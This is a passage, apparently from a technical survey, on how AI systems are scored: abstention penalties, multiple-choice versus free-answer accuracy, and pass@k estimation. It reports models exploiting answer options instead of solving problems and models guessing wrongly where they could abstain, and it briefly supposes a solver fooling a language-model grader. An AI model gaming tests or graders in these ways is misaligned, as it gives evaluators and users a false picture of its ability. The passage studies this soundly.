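Training may fix this. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a small model to follow whatever accuracy target the prompt gives. They trace the failure of earlier attempts to a training step that compares several responses to the same question and rescales their rewards by how much they vary. When a group of responses earns only two different rewards, the rescaling cancels the size of the penalty, so a penalty of 9 has the same effect as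 a penalty of 1. They removed the rescaling and limited the largest penalties. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, so it followed the target but fell short of 90%.

Abstaining more often made the remaining answers more accurate, which is evidence against a more basic objection. *Incentives or Ontology* (2025) argues that benchmarks cannot teach a model when to abstain, because it cannot detect when it lacks grounds for an answer. The model may only be recognising difficult types of question, but that is enough to make abstention useful.

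Others object on commercial grounds. In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing argues that confidence thresholds would harm the user experience, that users want confident answers, and that estimating a model's confidence takes more computation. Companies may therefore not want their products to abstain, but a benchmark can still count errors and abstentions separately.

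Kalai and colleagues accept that the right size for the penalty depends on context, since a wrong load limit for an elevator does more harm than a wrong acronym. Artificial Analysis (2025) distinguishes factual questions, where a model should never make up an answer, from tasks such as coding, where an attempt that may fail can still be useful. A scorer can avoid choosing one value by publishing the counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions so readers can apply their own penalty.

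### How often models guess in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong guesses but not abstentions. The current version, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes, reports three figures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- **Net score** is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that always abstains scores 0.
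- **Hallucination rate** is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly, which includes partial answers and abstentions. It shows how often a model guesses wrongly instead of admitting that it does not know.

Accuracy and net score rank different models first. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of only 46. It must therefore have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply an accuracy of about 59%.

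Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, so the rate needs to be read together with accuracy.

OpenAI's models guessed more often but improved during 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at their highest effort setting. Those figures predate the October update, which removed questions that had become too easy, so they are not directly comparable with the Gemini and Claude results.

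## Scoring a choice among given options

Choice accuracy is usually higher than completion accuracy on the same problems, and the options can raise it in four ways. A solver with no answer can guess correctly. The scorer can discard candidates whose value is not among the options. A solver that sees the options can work backwards from them, by testing each one or picking the one nearest to its own result. The wording of the options can also reveal the answer, even to a solver that has not read the question.

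Geometry solvers such as PGPSNet do not take the options as input, so only guessing and filtering can help them. Language models usually receive the options in their prompt and can benefit in all four ways.

### Guessing and its correction

The guessing ceiling calculated for PGPSNet extends to any number of options. For a solver that truly solves a share s of the problems and picks at random among m options on the rest, the expected choice accuracy is

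c = s + (1 − s)/m.

With four options, a solver that solves 60% of the problems scores about 70%. Rearranging the formula gives the correction for guessing:

s = (c − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m).

Dividing the number of wrong answers by m − 1 and subtracting that from the number of right answers gives the same result. For 700 right and 300 wrong answers to four-option questions, this gives 700 − 300/3 = 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. Each wrong answer therefore loses 1/(m − 1) points, which is the penalty for a confidence threshold of 1/m.

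The correction assumes that the solver either knows the answer or picks among all the options with equal probability. Real solvers break this assumption, which can make the corrected score too high or too low. If the solver in the example can rule out one wrong option on every problem it fails, its guesses are right a third of the time and it scores 73.3%. The correction returns 64.4%, which is too high. If the wrong options match typical mistakes, and the solver makes one of those mistakes on every problem it fails, it scores 60% and the correction returns 46.7%, which is too low.

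If every question has the same number of options, the correction never changes the order of two solvers tested on the same questions. It does widen the margin of error, multiplying it by 4/3 with four options and by 2 with two options.

The correction for guessing also should not be applied to a solver that declines to guess. Chen and colleagues tested three neural networks that treated GeoQA as a choice among four labels and always picked one. The best of them scored 39.5%, which the correction reduces to 19.3%. Their own solver, NGS, reports "no result" instead of guessing, so its 57.4% in the same table needs no correction. The published scores therefore understate how far NGS was ahead.

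### Filtering the solver's own candidates

GeoQA's executor, as noted earlier, skips programs whose value matches no option and reports "no result" if none is left.

The filter works because most faulty programs give values that are not on the list. Suppose a program has probability p of giving the correct value and probability d of giving one of the wrong options. If its value matches an option, the probability that it is correct rises to p/(p + d). In the triangle example, a random program gives the correct value 25% of the time and the wrong option 14 about 8% of the time. If faulty programs never give any of the other wrong options, a value on the list is correct about 76% of the time. The filter helps less when the wrong options imitate real mistakes more closely, because d is then larger.

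Chen and colleagues measured accuracy at three beam widths on 754 test problems. They compared NGS-Auxiliary, a version of NGS with extra training tasks, with Seq2Prog + Diagram, a simpler network that also reads the text and the diagram. They published the percentages of right answers and "no result" outcomes, and the remaining percentage is wrong answers.

| Solver | Beam width | Right | Wrong | No result |
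|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGS-Auxiliary | 1 | 46.3 | 12.5 | 41.2 |
| NGS-Auxiliary | 10 | 60.0 | 26.5 | 13.5 |
| NGS-Auxiliary | 100 | 63.9 | 33.2 | 2.86 |
| Seq2Prog + Diagram | 1 | 33.8 | 12.2 | 54.0 |
| Seq2Prog + Diagram | 10 | 53.4 | 27.1 | 19.5 |
| Seq2Prog + Diagram | 100 | 59.9 | 36.2 | 3.91 |

At a beam width of one, the filter cannot add correct answers because the solver has no second candidate. It only relabels some wrong answers as "no result". The 46.3% is therefore the share of problems where the single program was correct.

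Widening the beam from 1 to 100 cut NGS-Auxiliary's "no result" share by 38.3 points, while the shares of right and wrong answers rose by about 17.6 and 20.7 points. These are net changes, since a wider beam can also change an answer the solver already had. The extra answers were right 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. About half were right between widths of 1 and 10, but only 37% between 10 and 100. Some of the gain would remain without any options, because the executor also skips programs that contain errors. The table does not separate this effect from that of the options.

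Widening the beam helped the weaker solver more. NGS-Auxiliary led by 12.5 points at a width of 1, by 6.6 at 10 and by 4.0 at 100. The lead at width 100 is about 30 problems, which chance could explain. The scores at that width alone make the two networks look nearly equal, although NGS-Auxiliary was far more likely to write a correct program at the first attempt.

Some researchers also treat a low "no result" share as a merit. Ning, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Symbolic Character-Aware Model for Solving Geometry Problems*, report 11.94% for their solver SCA-GPS, against 14.86% for NGS, and take this as a sign that it learned more reasonable solving logic. The beam table shows that a longer search alone can also lower the share. Ning and colleagues used a beam width of 10, the usual setting for NGS, so their comparison is probably fair. A better sign of progress is that SCA-GPS was more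 accurate than NGS (64.1% against 60.0%) and gave slightly fewer wrong answers (24.0% against 25.1%).

### Working backwards from the options

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Solving x³ + x = 130 takes some algebra, but a solver given the options can substitute each one and see that 5 works. Elimination needs even less knowledge. In the triangle with legs 6 and 8, the hypotenuse must be longer than 8 and shorter than 14, which rules out the options 7 and 14. A solver that doesn't know the Pythagorean theorem can then guess between 10 and 12 and be right half the time.

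*Inter-GPS* describes GEOS, a 2015 solver for SAT-style geometry questions, as choosing the option that best satisfies all the constraints in the problem. The Inter-GPS solver instead derives a value before it uses the options.

Language models can do all of this without instruction. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on questions from 15 benchmarks, with and without options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. The difference was larger for reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of steps before answering.

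To separate this from luck, Raman and colleagues calculated how far each score with options exceeds the score that guessing would produce. If a model scores A without options and B with k options, its excess is

E = B − [A + (1 − A)/k].

If a model scores 50% without options, guessing among four options on the problems it missed would raise its expected score to 62.5%. If it scores 80% with the options, its excess is 17.5 points. Nearly every model had a positive excess.

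Picking the option nearest to the answer it gave without options explained only some of the cases where a model was right with options and wrong without them. For reasoning models, the correct option was the nearest one in about 23% of these cases. The share was much higher for some small models, such as 86% for Google's Gemma 3 12B. In the remaining cases, the model must have eliminated options, tested them, or started the problem again after finding no match.

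The size of these gaps depends on how the researchers marked the free answers. Raman and colleagues used a script that compares numbers and algebraic expressions, so it can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. Some of the 30 to 40 points may therefore come from marking errors.

Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem by using only numerical questions. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, they took 670 atmospheric science problems from an existing multiple-choice benchmark. In one condition, the model received four options and returned a letter. In the other, it received no options and wrote a program to compute the answer. The researchers corrected the multiple-choice scores for guessing and marked the programs at several tolerances, so that neither luck nor strict rounding could explain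 the difference between conditions.

| Model | Options, raw | Options, corrected for guessing | Program, 5% tolerance | Program, 20% tolerance | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5 | 92.7 | 60.0 | 61.9 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.5 | 84.7 | 53.0 | 55.7 | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.1 | 84.1 | 43.3 | 45.8 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 73.5 | 49.6 | 53.0 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.3 | 51.1 | 27.2 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
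| Qwen 2.5 72B | 57.0 | 42.7 | 19.3 | 21.9 | 20.8 |

The scores with options for DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen come from the original benchmark's paper. The ranking changes with the format. DeepSeek V4 Flash beats GPT-5.5 by 8 points when the models are given options but trails it by 6 to 7 points when they are not.

The models' responses showed how some of the rescues happened. On problems where a model's program was far off, the model often wrote the same wrong value in its multiple-choice response and then chose the nearest option. In some responses, it also wrote that the calculated value was not on the list.

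Having to write a working program could widen the gap for models that program poorly. On a separate set of problems, Ran and colleagues found that models able to program scored within about three points of their results in ordinary prose. The programming requirement therefore explains little of the gap for the stronger models, but for the weakest models the measured gap is an upper limit.

Nearest-value matching can also lead a solver to a wrong option. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question that asks for the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen double in volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.88 J/K, which is the change in the gas alone, and picked the closest option, 3.2 J/K. The correct answer is 0, because the surroundings lose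 as much entropy as the gas gains.

### Answering without the question

The nitrogen question is also flawed because nine of its ten options have the unit J/K and the correct one is a bare 0. A solver could pick the odd one out without reading the question. Another example in the paper is about the parts that bacterial cells lack, and its correct option is much longer than the others.

To measure how common such cues are, Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to find the correct option from the options alone, then tested it on questions it had not seen in training. The table adds the correction for guessing so that benchmarks with different numbers of options can be compared.

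| Benchmark | Options | Accuracy without the question | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 4 | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10 | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10 | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 2 | 83% | 66% |

These figures show how much information the options contain, but an ordinary model may use less of it. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that also sees the question may not use these cues at all.

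Larger models do well from the answer options alone, without special training. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, giving them only the options. All 12 scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions.

The researchers then read the models' written reasoning to see how they answered without the question. Some used shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often they recalled facts about the options, eliminated false statements or tried to work out what the question had been. On ARC, when a model inferred a question and answered correctly, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly. Balepur and colleagues therefore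 argue that success without the question is not always a flaw, since eliminating false statements is one of the skills that such exams test. Written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, so they treat it as soft evidence, even though it passed three consistency checks.

Reasoning for longer helps less when the question is missing. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, a 2026 paper on legal benchmarks, tested this on 400 questions that had already passed a screening step. One model scored 73.8% with the question and 34.3% from the options alone. Instructing it to reason step by step raised these scores to 80.5% and 38.8%, though chance could explain the second increase.

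A model may also recognise the options because it saw the whole question in training. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) showed 14 models the options from medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. The strongest models succeeded on about one question in four. However, their accuracy held up on questions they could not reconstruct, so memory is unlikely to be the main source of their scores. The test is inconclusive because a model can infer a question it has never seen or fail to reconstruct one it saw in training.

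Accuracy measured without the question, or without the video it is about, needs to be compared with chance. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that models answering questions about videos kept about half of their multiple-choice accuracy when they did not see the video. Much of that could come from guessing, since a model that scores 60% on four-option questions would keep 42% of its accuracy by choosing at random.

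### What happens when the options disappear

Other studies measured the total effect of removing the options. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that mean accuracy on medical questions fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, with another language model judging the free answers. If every question had four options, guessing would lift a score of 50.9% to about 63%, so it could explain about 12 of the 31 points. The two largest drops were in Google's MedGemma models, which are specialised for medicine.

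*SpatiaLab* (2026) tested 25 models on spatial reasoning about images and found that they scored 23.0 points higher on average with answer options than without. People scored 22.6 points higher with options. A large gap therefore doesn't prove that a model is exploiting the test in a way that people do not.

Options can also lead a model to a wrong answer. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) gave five commercial models the same questions about long recordings with and without options, and scored the open answers against a rubric. The model was right only with options in 19% of cases and only without them in 6%. It was right in both formats in 21% of cases and wrong in both in 15%. The remaining 39% or so had partly correct open answers. On one summarisation question, all five models answered correctly without options, but four chose a more dramatic wrong answer when given the options.

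The choice format can hide a loss of ability. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compared language models before and after pruning, which deletes some of a model's internal weights to make it smaller. To compare formats with different starting scores, it divided each drop in accuracy by the accuracy that the model could have lost in that format. The result was 0.05 for multiple choice, 0.21 for open answers, and 0.10 when the models saw the candidate answers but still had to write out their own.

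Removing the options also changes how models rank. When Chandak and colleagues compared rankings on questions that make sense without options, OpenAI's GPT models tended to rise in the open format, while several models with public weights fell, including Meta's Llama 4 Scout on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Scores on that set dropped by more than 20 points, and the best model tested reached only about 60%. A benchmark that looks nearly solved with options can therefore still separate strong models when the options are removed.

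### Why researchers still use options

A script can mark a multiple-choice answer by comparing one letter with another. It needs no numerical tolerance, unit conversion or judge, and it gives the same verdict every time. Free answers need one of the checking methods used for completion accuracy, all of which make mistakes. Chandak and colleagues favour free answers but still suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside them. A solver might learn to fool a language model that marks its answers, for example by writing vague answers or several at once, so a high score on free answers but not on multiple choice would be suspicious.

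Some questions also need their options. "Which of the following is true?" can't be answered without a list, and a question about the best treatment may have several defensible answers until the options narrow it down. Options also make it easier to compare models with people. The pass mark of a multiple-choice exam comes from people who saw the options, so a model that scores 50.9% without them can't be counted as failing an exam with a pass mark of 60%.

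Chandak and colleagues found that testing 17 models with free answers cost no more in total than testing them with multiple choice, even including the marking by a second model. Models wrote longer responses when they had options. They typically solved the problem first, and if their answer was not on the list, they tried again or went through the options one by one.

Easy marking can also conceal errors in the benchmark. Ran and colleagues found defective reference answers in 19 of the 67 templates behind their 670 questions. Removing the affected questions raised the programs' accuracy by 6 to 18 points but multiple-choice accuracy by only 2 to 6. Models had often chosen the listed answer even when it was wrong. A gap of 12 to 27 points between the formats remained after the removal.

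### Attempts to repair the format

The simplest fix is to add more options. Going from four to ten cuts a blind guess's chance of success from 25% to 10%, but the new options may add cues that a model could learn to use. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and the classifier that did not see the question did better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, as the table above shows. Raman and colleagues found the opposite for most models that had no special training, although reasoning models still extracted more from MMLU-Pro's options than other models did from MMLU's.

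Making the wrong options more similar to the right answer has little effect on its own. *The Benchmark Illusion* replaced the usual wrong options with those that shared the most letter sequences with the right answer. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 85.0% before pruning and from 86.8% to 82.1% after it, so multiple-choice accuracy still did not reflect most of the damage from pruning.

Another repair is to replace one of the options with "none of the above". Raman and colleagues replaced the correct answer in one question out of k, where k is the number of options, and a random wrong option in the others. This makes elimination and nearest-value matching riskier, because the correct value may not be listed. When models answered freely before seeing the options, the replacement lowered most reasoning models' scores by 2 to 15 points. One version of DeepSeek-R1 chose "none of the above" in only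 58% of the cases where that was the correct answer. The repair also introduces a bias toward the new option. When reasoning models saw only the options, they chose "none of the above" 56% of the time, although it was correct 25% of the time, apparently because they suspected a trick question.

A related option, "all of the above", is a strong cue. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) counted 78 questions in its MMLU sample with an option that refers to the others. That option was correct in 41 of them, so a solver that always chose it would be right about half the time. In 37 of those 41 questions it was in the last position, D. Such options also complicate another common fix, which is to ask the question several times with the options rotated and combine the answers, because "above" stops making sense when the option moves up. With step-by-step reasoning, rotation gave the highest accuracy in seven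 of the study's eight pairings of model and benchmark, so a scorer who uses it should usually expect a higher score as well as a steadier one.

Test writers can also remove the cues from individual questions. Balepur and colleagues describe a question asking which object best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, with the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found the answer without seeing the question, because the car engine was the only object that does not belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model failed. This is a single example, but the remedy follows an old rule of exam writing that all options should be the same kind of thing. Running a model on a benchmark with the questions removed takes little work and can find such items, but the items it finds depend on the model.

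Hiding the options until the model has finished reasoning leaves the questions unchanged. Raman and colleagues found that multiple choice remained a good guide to open-answer performance when the options were hidden this way. The method works for models that can pick a letter without further reasoning, but reasoning models start reasoning again when the options appear and can then work backwards from them.

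The most thorough fix is to remove the options and score free answers. Sharma and colleagues did this with GeoQA's test set. They argue that the task is harder but more realistic, since real geometry problems rarely come with four answers to choose from. Their solver scored 42.3%, compared with 28.0% for a model they trained from the same base to reason in prose.

Numerical geometry problems are easy to ask without answer options, but questions from general benchmarks often are not. Chandak and colleagues asked human annotators which questions were specific enough to stand alone and had only one correct answer. Fewer than half qualified, and these leaned towards science and engineering, with far fewer from law, psychology and history. A fair comparison between the formats therefore has to use only the qualifying questions for both.

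The study also measured how well automatic scoring methods agree with careful marking, using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On hard competition mathematics problems from MATH, a small language model that compared free answers with the reference answer reached 0.97. Ordinary multiple choice reached 0.26, and in 85% of its errors it counted a problem as solved although the free answer was wrong.

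One alternative was to show the model each option separately, ask whether it was correct, and give credit only if all the verdicts were right. The total score was about 50%, compared with 52% for marking free answers. But agreement between the two methods was only 0.43, so credit often went to different problems.

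## Computing top-k accuracy and pass@k

Top-k accuracy and pass@k both give credit if any of several candidates is correct. Top-k accuracy is computed from a ranked list and pass@k from independent samples, so they need different calculations.

### Ranked lists and independent samples

To compute top-k accuracy, a scorer checks the first k candidates on the solver's list. The protocol has to specify whether crashed programs and duplicates keep their places. Two programs that differ only in the order they list a triangle's legs are the same solution, so a top-3 list that includes both has only two distinct attempts. The report should also state the beam width, because the first three candidates from a beam of ten can differ from the three that a beam of three returns.

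To compute pass@k, a scorer draws n samples for each problem under fixed settings, where n is at least k, checks them all and counts the number correct, c. An estimator, derived below, turns n, c and k into a score. The protocol must also define what counts as a pass. *HLS-Eval* (Abi-Karam and Hao, 2025), a benchmark of 94 hardware designs, reports separate pass@k scores for whether the code parses, compiles, runs its tests and converts into a circuit.

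The pass@k estimator cannot score a ranked list because it ignores order. Suppose one of ten candidates is correct. Top-3 accuracy is 1 if that candidate is among the first three and 0 otherwise, while the pass@3 estimator gives 0.3 in both cases. On the triangle problem, beam search scores lower than random sampling at k = 1 (0 against 0.25) and higher at k = 3 (1 against 0.58).

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation*, mix the ideas of top-k accuracy and pass@k. They report pass@1, pass@3 and pass@5 because they think developers mainly use a model's top five outputs, but they compute the scores from 20 independent samples per problem. Their pass@5 therefore measures five random draws, and the five suggestions that a coding tool ranks and displays could do better or worse.

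### From SPoC to the Codex paper

The Codex paper by Chen and colleagues credits pass@k to *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019), a study of translating pseudocode into C++ programs. Its network proposes up to 100 translations of each line. A search then tries combinations of lines, from most to least probable, until a program passes the public test cases or the budget runs out. The program counts as correct only if it also passes hidden tests. The system solved about 25% of the test programs with only the most probable translation, and 44.7% with the best search method and a budget of 100 trials.

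Kulal and colleagues call this measure "success rate at B", where B is the number of trials. They don't use the name pass@k, and k in their paper is the number of public test cases. Since the search follows a ranking, the measure is closer to top-k accuracy than to pass@k. The candidate translations also limit the success rate, however large B is. On one of the two test sets, 44.8% of the programs had at least one line with no correct translation among the 100 candidates, so the limit was 55.2%. *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation*, a 2020 follow-up on the same data, also used a budget of B attempts over ranked candidates.

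Chen and colleagues replaced the ranked search with independent samples. They tested Codex on HumanEval, 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. The 12-billion-parameter version scored 28.8% on pass@1, 46.8% on pass@10 and 72.3% on pass@100. GPT-J, a general model with publicly available weights, scored 11.6% on pass@1 and 27.7% on pass@100. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) already listed a model with a pass@1 of 69.5%, close to Codex's pass@100.

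### The unbiased estimator

If each sample is correct with probability p, then k independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The simplest way to estimate it is to draw k samples and record 1 if any is correct and 0 otherwise. This estimate is right on average but very noisy.

A scorer with n samples can treat every possible group of k samples as one such trial. There are C(n, k) groups, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If c samples are correct, n − c are wrong, and C(n − c, k) of the groups contain only wrong samples. The share of groups with at least one correct sample is therefore

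1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Each group is a set of k independent attempts, so its expected result is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the average over all groups has the same expected value. The estimator is therefore unbiased, meaning its long-run average equals the true pass@k for any n of at least k. Chen and colleagues prove this algebraically. The number of correct samples c follows a binomial distribution, and the identity C(n − c, k) × C(n, c) / C(n, k) = C(n − k, c) reduces the expected value of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) to (1 − p)^k.

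Suppose a problem has ten samples, two of them correct, and k = 3. There are 120 possible groups of three samples, and 56 of them contain no correct sample, so the pass@3 estimate is 1 − 56/120 ≈ 0.533. If fewer than k samples are wrong, every group contains a correct one and the estimate is 1. The benchmark score is the mean of these estimates over all problems.

Binomial coefficients quickly become too large for ordinary computer arithmetic; C(200, 100) has 59 digits. Scripts avoid computing them by multiplying the factors 1 − k/i for every i from n − c + 1 to n and subtracting the product from 1. In the example, the factors are 1 − 3/9 and 1 − 3/10. Their product is 0.467, and 1 − 0.467 again gives 0.533.

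### Why the plug-in formula is too low

Estimating p as c/n and plugging it into the definition gives 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which for the example is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488 instead of 0.533. This is equivalent to drawing three samples from the pool of ten and putting each one back before the next draw. The same wrong sample can then be drawn more than once, so the chance that all three are wrong is 8/10 × 8/10 × 8/10. Without replacement, it is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, which is lower.

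One example does not show which formula is better, because the true p is unknown. The next table assumes that p is 0.2, so the true pass@3 is 0.488, and lists what each formula gives for every possible result of ten samples.

| Correct samples out of 10 | Chance of this result | Unbiased estimator | Plug-in formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 26.8% | 0.300 | 0.271 |
| 2 | 30.2% | 0.533 | 0.488 |
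| 3 | 20.1% | 0.708 | 0.657 |
| 4 | 8.8% | 0.833 | 0.784 |
| 5 or more | 3.3% | 0.917 or more | 0.875 or more |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 0.488 | 0.451 |

The plug-in formula is exact when two samples are correct, but it is too low on average because the curve (1 − x)^k is steeper at small x. When c/n falls below p, the estimated failure rate rises by more than it drops when c/n is equally far above p.

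The bias shrinks as n grows, so a solver can seem to improve just because it was sampled more. For a solver with p = 0.1 on every problem, the true pass@10 is 0.65, but the plug-in formula gives about 0.57 on average with 20 samples per problem and 0.64 with 200. *PythonSaga* (2024) points out that the evaluation of the code model StarCoder used both sample sizes, 200 for models with public weights and 20 for models available only through a paid interface. The unbiased estimator makes scores with different n comparable, although scores from fewer samples are noisier.

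### How noisy the estimate is

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive exact formulas for the variance of the unbiased estimator. One way to obtain it is to compare two groups of k samples from the same n. If the groups share j samples, they contain 2k − j different ones, and both groups fail only if all of those are wrong. The variance for one problem is therefore

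Σ h(j) (1 − p)^(2k − j) − (1 − p)^(2k),

where the sum runs over all possible overlaps j, and h(j) = C(k, j) × C(n − k, k − j) / C(n, k) is the chance that two random groups share exactly j samples.

With p = 0.2 and k = 3, the standard deviation of the pass@k estimate for one problem is 0.50 with three samples and 0.25 with ten. On a benchmark of 164 such problems, the standard deviation of the whole score falls from 3.9 points to 1.9. When k equals n, there is only one group of k samples, so the estimate for each problem is again either 0 or 1. It therefore helps to draw many more samples than k. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem for values of k up to 100.

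More samples do not remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of problems. For pass@1, Milletarì and Kundu combine this uncertainty and the sampling noise in one formula. With M problems and N samples per problem, the variance of the mean is

(τ² + average of p(1 − p)/N) / M,

where τ² is the variance of the success probabilities between problems. In one of their examples, a solver succeeds with probability 0.2 on three quarters of the tasks and 0.8 on the rest. On 100 such tasks the standard deviation is 4.8 points with one sample per task and 2.9 points with ten, and no number of samples brings it below 2.6. That limit applies to a claim about tasks in general. For a claim about those particular 100 tasks, more samples can make the uncertainty as small as desired.

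### What pass@1 does and does not fix

Pass@1 limits what pass@k can be but does not determine it. The lower limit is pass@1 itself, as noted earlier. The upper limit follows from the shape of 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises steeply at first and then flattens. For a curve of this shape, called concave, the average of the values is never higher than the value at the average. Therefore

pass@1 ≤ pass@k ≤ 1 − (1 − pass@1)^k.

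Both limits can be reached. A solver that always succeeds on half of the problems and never on the others has a pass@1 and a pass@10 of 0.5. A solver that succeeds half the time on every problem also has a pass@1 of 0.5, but its pass@10 is 1 − 0.5^10, or about 0.999.

Real solvers fall between the two limits. Codex had a pass@1 of 28.8%, which gives an upper limit of 96.7% at k = 10, but its pass@10 was 46.8%. This comparison is rough because the two Codex scores may come from different sampling temperatures. Solvers with similar pass@1 can also differ in pass@10. In the 2023 survey's HumanEval table, OpenAI's code-davinci-001 scored 39.0% on pass@1 and 60.6% on pass@10, while Meta's Code Llama Python 7B scored 38.4% and 70.3%.

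Two models can also swap ranks between pass@1 and pass@10. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 led Code Llama Python 13B by 47.0% to 43.3% on pass@1 but trailed it by 74.9% to 77.4% on pass@10. The 2.5-point gap on pass@10 is only about four HumanEval problems, and the survey collected its scores from different papers, so this reversal is weaker evidence than the ten-point gap.

A similar check applies to how a score rises with k. Adding one more attempt after k attempts raises the score by the average of p(1 − p)^k, which shrinks as k grows. The survey lists Meta's LLaMA 65B at 23.7% for pass@1, 26.6% for pass@10 and 79.3% for pass@100, a rise of about 0.3 points per attempt up to k = 10 and about 0.6 points per attempt after that. The three scores cannot all come from the same samples, so either the sampling settings differed or the table contains an error.

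### How scores grow with k

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured pass@k, which they call coverage, for up to 10,000 samples per problem. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Gemma 2B's pass@k rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. On 128 competition mathematics problems from MATH, Llama 3 8B's rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of the software issues in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56% with 250.

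Many of the curves are nearly straight over several orders of magnitude when k is on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase in samples adds about the same number of percentage points. A line cannot continue past 100%, so Brown and colleagues fit the curve exp(a × k^b), where a and b are constants. It fits most of their results well, but not those for Llama 3 8B on MiniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems.

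Some scores stop rising as k grows, and others stay at zero. All eight models in the Pythia family scored zero on CodeContests even after 10,000 samples, which could mean that their success probabilities are zero or too small to detect. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Llama 3 70B could not reach 100% because one reference answer was wrong. A large k can therefore expose benchmark errors that would look like ordinary failures after a single attempt.

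The slow growth is surprising because the failure rate on any single problem, (1 − p)^k, shrinks exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) traces it to the distribution of p across problems. After k attempts, a solver has probably solved the problems with p well above 1/k and failed those with p well below it, so the unsolved share is roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. If the share of problems with p below a small value x is proportional to x^α, the unsolved share shrinks in proportion to k^(−α), which is a power law.

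If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the unsolved share after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. If every problem had p = 0.5, the share would be 0.2% after 9 attempts and practically zero after 99. The growth of pass@k at large k therefore depends almost entirely on the hardest problems.

### Forecasting beyond the samples

The unbiased estimator needs at least k samples per problem, so a scorer with 16 samples cannot use it for pass@1000. The most common way to extrapolate is to plot the scores on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line through them, which assumes a power law. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why this works badly. The points come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and some are noisier than others.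 The power law may also hold only at large k, or not at all.

Suppose the failure rate after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.05/k^0.1. The first term is larger up to k = 10, so a straight line on log-log axes through the values at k = 1 and k = 10 predicts a failure rate of 0.24% at k = 1000. The true rate is 2.6%, because the second term is much larger than the first by then.

Kazdan and colleagues instead model the success probabilities. They assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They choose the parameters that best explain the number of successes and attempts on each problem. This treats a problem with no success in ten attempts as probably hard, but not as impossible. The forecast is then

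pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function.

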